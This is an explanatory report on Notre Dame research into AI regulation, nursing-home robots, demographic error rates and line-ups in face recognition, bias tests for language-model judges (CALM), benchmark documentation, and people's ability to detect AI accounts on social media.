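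The team's summary for Brookings, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, describes a trade-off in which all four texts made managers attach more importance to safety but plan to adopt less AI. Not every effect in the study was statistically significant. The average manager planned to use AI in 3.4 processes. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier working paper on the experiment, estimated that the text about the bill cut that number by about 16%, or roughly half a process. The texts on existing law and on data privacy raised managers' concern about privacy, while the text on the industry's own regulator raised their concern about bias and transparency. None of the texts appeared to make managers worry more about layoffs.

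The managers also divided up a hypothetical AI budget. Those who read about the bill gave three percentage points more to planning an AI strategy, taking most of it from staff training and software from outside suppliers. Lee and colleagues write that regulation seems to force firms to "think". But planned adoption also fell, and it fell more among smaller firms, those with revenue under $10 million. Managers in transport did not cut their adoption plans, perhaps because their regulator had promised to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles.

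Managers also planned for less AI after being reminded of existing law, even though the reminder described no new duty. At least part of the measured effect was therefore a reaction to hearing about legal risk rather than to a new rule. If regulation works partly by making managers think about legal risk, its effect may fade once they stop thinking about it.

The team also acknowledges that it measured stated intentions, not behaviour. Managers can call safety very important, or cancel a hypothetical project, without consequence. A year later, a competitor's success or a lawyer's advice may influence their decisions much more than a paragraph in a survey. The team suggests that regulation might benefit consumers through greater safety, but the experiment did not measure harm, and a company that cuts back might drop either its most dangerous use of AI or its most valuable one. The working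 paper also dates from 2019, before language models reached most offices, so the direction of the effects is a better guide to the present than their size.

### Liability and the law faculty

Little of ND-TEC's research on civilian AI regulation or liability comes from Notre Dame's law faculty. O'Connell writes about weapons, and much of the legal expertise in these experiments came from outside the university. Waldman was at Northeastern University's law school, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was a justice of the California Supreme Court when the working paper appeared.

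That working paper argues that fear of legal claims could discourage a company from adopting AI at all. American law can already hold a company responsible for negligent use of AI, or for biased hiring decisions even when nobody intended the bias. Automation may lead to more claims because auditors can examine a program's decisions more easily than a person's. Avoiding AI would be a bad result if the program was less biased than the people it would have replaced. Martin's argument would support moving part of the risk to the developer, at least where the developer made the system impossible for its users to correct.

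### Nursing-home robots and AI agents

Lee has also studied how automation affects staffing. With fellow economists Karen Eggleston and Toshiaki Iizuka, he examined Japanese nursing homes, which use robots to lift residents, help them move and monitor them in bed. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021) uses differences in robot subsidies between parts of Japan to estimate the robots' effect on staffing. Simply comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because a growing or well-run home may be more likely both to buy robots and to hire people. The subsidy method avoids this problem if subsidies affect staffing only by leading homes to buy robots.

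Three economists found that robots in nursing homes increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and made it easier for homes to keep staff. Regular nurses' monthly pay fell, which the economists thought was consistent with a lighter workload, though the nurses may not have seen the change as a benefit. Their later study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), followed homes over time and again found that employment and retention rose alongside robot adoption. Homes with robots also used fewer physical restraints and had fewer cases of pressure sores.

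These findings suggest that automation does not always destroy jobs, but they apply only partly to AI. Japan has an ageing population and a severe shortage of care workers, so a care home that saves labour on one task has other work for its staff. A robot that lifts residents also leaves most of a carer's job unchanged, whereas an AI agent that drafts reports or answers customers may take over much more of an office job, in a company that has no shortage of applicants.

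The Tech Ethics Lab's 2026 grants fund projects on such agents, one of them co-led by Lee. The project by Heng Xu, Cam Kormylo and Nan Zhang is based on the idea that agents should offer options and leave the choice to people. This is close to Martin's position, since it keeps a person able to take responsibility. But whoever designs the agent still decides which options appear and in what order, and a busy employee may accept the first. The projects are still plans, with no published findings. How often employees choose something other than the agent's first suggestion would be a useful measure for the Xu project.

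## Engineering tests of fairness and reliability

Notre Dame's computer scientists have counted the mistakes made by face recognition systems and, more recently, language models, and have found out whom those mistakes affect. This has to happen before anyone can be held accountable for the mistakes.

### How software compares two faces

A face recognition program uses a neural network to convert each face into a list of numbers. ArcFace, a network that Kevin Bowyer and colleagues have often tested, produces 512 numbers per face. The program then calculates the cosine similarity of two lists, a score that reaches 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. If the score is above a set threshold, the program reports that the photos show the same person.

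A face recognition system can wrongly match photos of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photos of the same person (a false non-match). Raising the similarity threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator sets the threshold at 0.40 for everyone, and that 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people from group A scores above it, compared with 5 in 10,000 from group B. In a million comparisons within each group, the program will make 100 wrongful matches in group A and 500 in group B. A single police search of a database with a million faces takes a million comparisons. Raising the threshold to 0.45 might reduce group B's wrongful matches to 100, but the program would then miss more genuine matches.

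Real systems often use one threshold for everyone, and *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that this can produce different error rates for different groups.

### Error rates by race and sex

Public concern grew in 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that one commercial program misidentified the sex of 34.7% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing a person's sex from a single photo is a different task from recognising a face. Bowyer's group and partners at the Florida Institute of Technology studied face recognition, starting with *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019), which tested four programs on photos of Black and white Americans.

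*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews the two teams' early work. Most of it used MORPH, a collection of police booking photos with controlled lighting and a grey background. The cleaned version had about 127,000 images of 26,400 people. Black and white women both had more false matches and more false non-matches than men of the same race. When the same threshold was used for everyone, Black people generally had more false matches and white people generally had more false non-matches.

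The gap between men and women depends heavily on the network. With one older training method, a network missed 9% of genuine pairs of Black men and 30% of genuine pairs of Black women, at a setting that allowed one false match in 100,000. The best network in the same study missed 0.07% of the Black men's pairs and 0.30% of the Black women's. For white men and women, it missed 0.19% and 0.61%. It still missed women's pairs three to four times as often as men's, but misses were rare on good photos.

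### Skin tone, training data, brightness and hair

Many news reports blamed darker skin for the false matches. To test this, K. S. Krishnapriya and colleagues took pairs of photos of different Black men. Some pairs had similarity scores high enough to risk a false match, and others had middling scores. If darker skin caused false matches, darker faces should have been more common in the high-scoring pairs. Three observers rated skin tone on a six-step scale, and the ratings were almost the same for both sets. A second experiment, with colour correction and automatic ratings, gave the same result.

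These experiments are evidence against the idea that darker skin by itself causes false matches. But they compared only Black men, and the observers placed almost none of them in the two lightest categories, so the experiments cannot show what causes the gap between races.

The teams also found no sign that the width, height or proportions of faces explained the gap between the sexes. Training a network on equal numbers of men and women did not close the gap either. In the best network, balanced training slightly increased the difference in missed matches for white people, from 0.42 to 0.56 percentage points.

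Brightness affects face recognition accuracy. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) found that photos carry the most usable detail when facial brightness is between about 160 and 205, on a scale where 255 is white. Groups differ in how many of their photos fall in that range. In *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025), Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues compared Black and white women's scores on pairs of photos of the same person. White women did worse, partly because many of their photos were overexposed. Choosing pairs with better or more similar lighting shrank the gap by 31 to 58%, depending on the method. The experiment did not cover false matches, where Black women usually do worse.

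Hair explains much of the gap in face recognition accuracy between men and women. In the MORPH dataset, the visible face filled 25 to 45% of most women's images and 45 to 70% of most men's, partly because women's hair more often covered their ears and the sides of the face. When Albiero and Bowyer (2020), in *Is Face Recognition Sexist?*, compared images that showed equal amounts of face, women went from having more false non-matches than men to having fewer. Women still had more false matches, and Albiero and Bowyer suggested that women's faces are inherently more alike.

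Two years later, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, pointed to beards and moustaches, which make men look more different from one another. When they balanced the test photos for how hair covered the face, the accuracy gap largely disappeared, so facial hair probably explains part of what had looked like a biological difference.

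### Does an explanation make the gap fair?

The title of Albiero and Bowyer's paper, "Is Face Recognition Sexist? No, Gendered Hairstyles and Biology Are", goes further than the evidence. If fairness means that errors fall about equally on different groups, a passport gate that wrongly turns away more women than men is unfair to women, whether the cause is the network or their hair. The researchers closed the gap in errors by choosing which photos to compare, which an airport cannot do with its travellers.

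An explanation does help show who can fix the problem. An office that takes driving licence photos can improve its lighting, as Pangelinan and colleagues recommend, and an operator who knows about the gap but doesn't improve the lighting bears some responsibility for it. But even their best result left more than 40% of the gap. Nobody can change the lighting in an old surveillance video, and asking women to change their hair would put the burden on the people the system already serves worse.

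Bowyer also sits on the advisory board of FaceTec, which sells face recognition technology. This is a reason to check his group's more reassuring conclusions carefully, although his latest work is not reassuring.

### Police searches and line-ups

When police search a database for a face, the program ranks the people in it by similarity. If the person they want is not in the database, every name the program returns is wrong. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) describes US government tests showing that false positives in such searches could differ between groups by a factor of 10 or even 100.

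*Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and King, 2023) found that blur and low resolution raised false identifications, and that under these conditions the gap between the sexes was much larger than the gap between Black and white people. An outside study using computer-generated faces, *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), found that false positives tended to be highest for Black people, especially Black women, and were often lowest for white men. As image quality fell, the gaps in false positives narrowed, while the gaps in missed matches widened.

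Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, propose a way to tell whether the person in a photo is in the database being searched. They run the search with ten separately trained copies of a network and trust the result only if all ten rank the same person first. On badly degraded photos, a threshold set in advance recognised under 2% of the people who were in the database, while the ten-network rule recognised 28 to 46%, depending on the database. When the rule accepted someone who was enrolled, it named the right person at least 97% of the time.

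The rule can still fail with good photos. All ten networks agreed on a wrong person in roughly 6 to 8% of searches for somebody who was not in the database. The networks share a design and training data, so they can make the same mistakes. This test used only photos of Black men, so it could not compare groups. The team's earlier work had found smaller gaps between groups with the rule than with fixed thresholds.

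Police may put a face recognition program's top result in a photo line-up, and if the match is wrong but a witness picks it, they may arrest an innocent person. Porcha Woodruff was arrested after a victim picked an old licence photo of her. She was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description did not mention a pregnancy. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested this step with 104 participants at Notre Dame. Each participant learned a man's face by sorting photos of him from photos of others. After a one-minute break, they viewed six photos one at a time. In most line-ups, the researchers had replaced the man with his closest look-alike from a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 booking photos. The other five photos stayed the same.

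Participants picked the look-alike in 8% of line-ups with the smallest database, 9% with the middle one and 20% with the largest. The average filler photo drew about 6%, 7% and 8% of choices, respectively. The look-alike from the largest database was more than twice as likely to be picked as a filler, and the difference was much smaller for the other two databases.

Argueta and colleagues also report that larger databases made witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average confidence after a choice was 6.2 out of 10 with the largest database, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest, and the difference between the largest and smallest could easily be due to chance.

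The experiment used Black men's photos and volunteers who had seen no crime, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real witnesses. But real databases are far larger, and a larger database is more likely to contain a near-double. The search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan covered 49 million photos. A witness who picks a near-double adds little independent evidence, since the software chose that person for looking like the culprit. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from holding a line-up for a suspect identified by face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person.

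### Software that claims to detect criminals

In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) argue that it makes no sense to ask software to tell from a face whether somebody is a criminal, though some researchers have claimed it can. They imagine photos of one man before he thinks of a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. A developer would have to decide which photos to label "criminal". Labelling all of them assumes that some people are born criminals, while changing the label partway assumes that planning a crime, committing it or being convicted changes a person's face. What counts as a crime can also vary while the face stays the same, since marijuana use may be legal under state law but illegal under federal law.

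They attribute the impressive results to flaws in the data. One paper reported 97% accuracy, but its "criminal" images were all printed police photos digitised with the same kind of camera. The "non-criminal" images were photos of live people from five other collections, in a different file format. A network could separate the two sets without learning anything about faces. The police photos also showed people who had been arrested, some of whom may have been innocent.

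Bowyer and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a simple classifier on police photos, labelled "criminal", and ordinary photos from the web, labelled "non-criminal". It sorted new images from the same two collections with 95.86% accuracy. But it also labelled 63% of 689 photos from a third collection "criminal", although their subjects were very unlikely to be convicts.

Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang had reported 89.5% accuracy in telling criminals from non-criminals in Chinese identity photos. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016), they defended this work, writing that their data were more realistic and of higher quality than those in similar psychological studies. But their non-criminal photos came from the internet and their criminal photos from the police, so the same objection applies.

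The argument about labels proves less than the argument about data. If juries are harsher on people with certain faces, a program could predict convictions slightly better than chance even if faces have no link to crime. One study that Bowyer and colleagues cite used photos from a single source and found that people could predict convictions slightly better than chance. But such a program would learn whom courts convict, and police who used it would repeat any prejudice behind the convictions.

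### CALM and language models as judges

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade the answers of others, because human graders are slow and expensive. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, which tests these grading models for bias. The team included Xiangliang Zhang and other Notre Dame researchers, as well as three researchers from IBM. None of the six models they tested was IBM's.

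In most of the tests, a judge first chooses the better of two answers. A language model then alters one answer, or the instructions, in a way that should not affect the choice, for example by adding an invented book citation to the worse answer. The judge chooses again, and CALM calculates how often the verdict holds:

RR = (1/N) × Σ I(yᵢ = ŷᵢ)

RR is the robustness rate, N is the number of cases, yᵢ is the first verdict in case i, and ŷᵢ is the verdict after the alteration. I equals 1 if the two verdicts agree and 0 if they differ. If 120 of 150 verdicts stay the same, the rate is 0.80. Verdicts can also change at random, so CALM repeats the question without alteration and reports a consistency rate for comparison.

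CALM covers twelve kinds of bias. It uses the robustness rate to measure the effects of nine: the order of the answers, their length, the name of the model that wrote them, majority opinion, irrelevant details, faulty reasoning, fake authorities, emotional tone, and mentions of the writer's identity, such as being a refugee. For the other three, it tests whether step-by-step reasoning changes a judge's accuracy, whether judges favour their own answers, and whether telling a judge that an answer has been revised affects the score.

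The table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same for three of the models:

| Change | ChatGPT | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths and science questions** | | | |
| None | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Longer answer | 90.0 | 97.7 | 95.2 |
| Emotional tone | 80.4 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| **Questions from human-preference data** | | | |
| None | 90.6 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Order of answers | 56.6 | 77.6 | 83.2 |
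| Claimed majority opinion | 68.8 | 79.1 | 61.0 |
| Fake citation | 66.2 | 78.7 | 86.5 |
| Writer's identity | 67.9 | 81.4 | 91.4 |

Claude 3.5 was the most stable judge overall, but a claim about what most people preferred changed far more of its verdicts than it did GPT-4o's. Mentioning the writer's identity changed almost none of Claude's verdicts beyond its usual inconsistency. The tests of majority opinion, citations and identity used only 150 cases each, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

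Some changed verdicts are defensible. The judges tended to mark down emotional answers, and a person might reasonably think that a frightened tone makes a maths answer worse. The measure of self-preference has a different flaw, because it ignores whether a model scores its own answers higher or lower than other models do. Qwen2 gave its own answers an average of 7.64, while other models gave them 6.58. ChatGPT scored its own answers lower than other models did, at 5.21 against 5.72, but CALM still counts the difference as bias.

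All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores should not be applied to current models, but the problem persists. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which is about a different method despite its name, still treats order, length and a preference for related models as biases to correct. Its method, CallM, adjusts a judge's confidence after the fact. If a judge was 80% sure of answers from its own model family but people agreed only 65% of the time (invented figures), CallM would lower its confidence for that group. In tests, this reduced such errors and made the judge better at predicting human preferences. The method assumes that human preferences are the right standard, but people can also favour long or confident answers.

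### Benchmark Cards

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and a high score means little to someone who does not know what the tasks measure. *BenchmarkCards*, by Sokol, Daly and colleagues including Nuno Moniz (2024), proposes a standard card describing each benchmark's objectives, methods, data sources and limitations. In the team's studies with people who create and use benchmarks, the cards made choosing a benchmark easier. The project, supported by the Tech Ethics Lab, also built a public database of cards.

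A benchmark's card can help a hospital avoid choosing a model based on a general knowledge test, or relying on an English-only test for patients who speak Spanish. The card cannot correct errors in the answer key or reveal flaws that the benchmark's creators missed. It also cannot show whether a model was trained on the benchmark's questions, because that depends on the model's training data.

People also have to act on the information in a card. The paper that reported 97% accuracy at detecting criminals described where its photos came from and acknowledged that the two sets differed in camera, lighting and resolution. It treated the differences as mostly negligible, and the journal published it. A card would have made the flaw easier to find, but the information was already in the paper.

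### Spotting AI accounts

Paul Brenner's group studied whether people can recognise a language model in conversation. In "LLMs Among Us" (2024), people and AI accounts discussed issues on a version of the social network Mastodon. The group gave the AI accounts ten personas and ran them on GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude. Participants knew that some accounts were AI, but not how many. After each of three rounds, they said which accounts they thought were AI. They were right only 42% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. An account's persona affected their judgments much more than its model did.

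If most accounts are AI and participants assume that an account is human unless something looks odd, they can score below 50% even if the AI accounts did not seem more human than the people did. The share of AI accounts that participants caught and the share of humans they mistook for AI are therefore more informative than the overall score.

In a larger follow-up, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues asked more than 1,000 people to tell AI posts from human ones in discussion threads. These participants also did poorly. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which used Reddit conversations, longer threads did not make the task noticeably easier. Participants said the AI threads were recognizable because they were too polite and formal, with little slang, swearing or personal storytelling.

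An operator can remove most of those clues by telling the model to be rude and invent a life story, which may be why personas mattered so much in Brenner's experiment. The models in that experiment are also several generations old. Platforms that want to find AI accounts will probably need other evidence, such as how often an account posts or whether many accounts act together.
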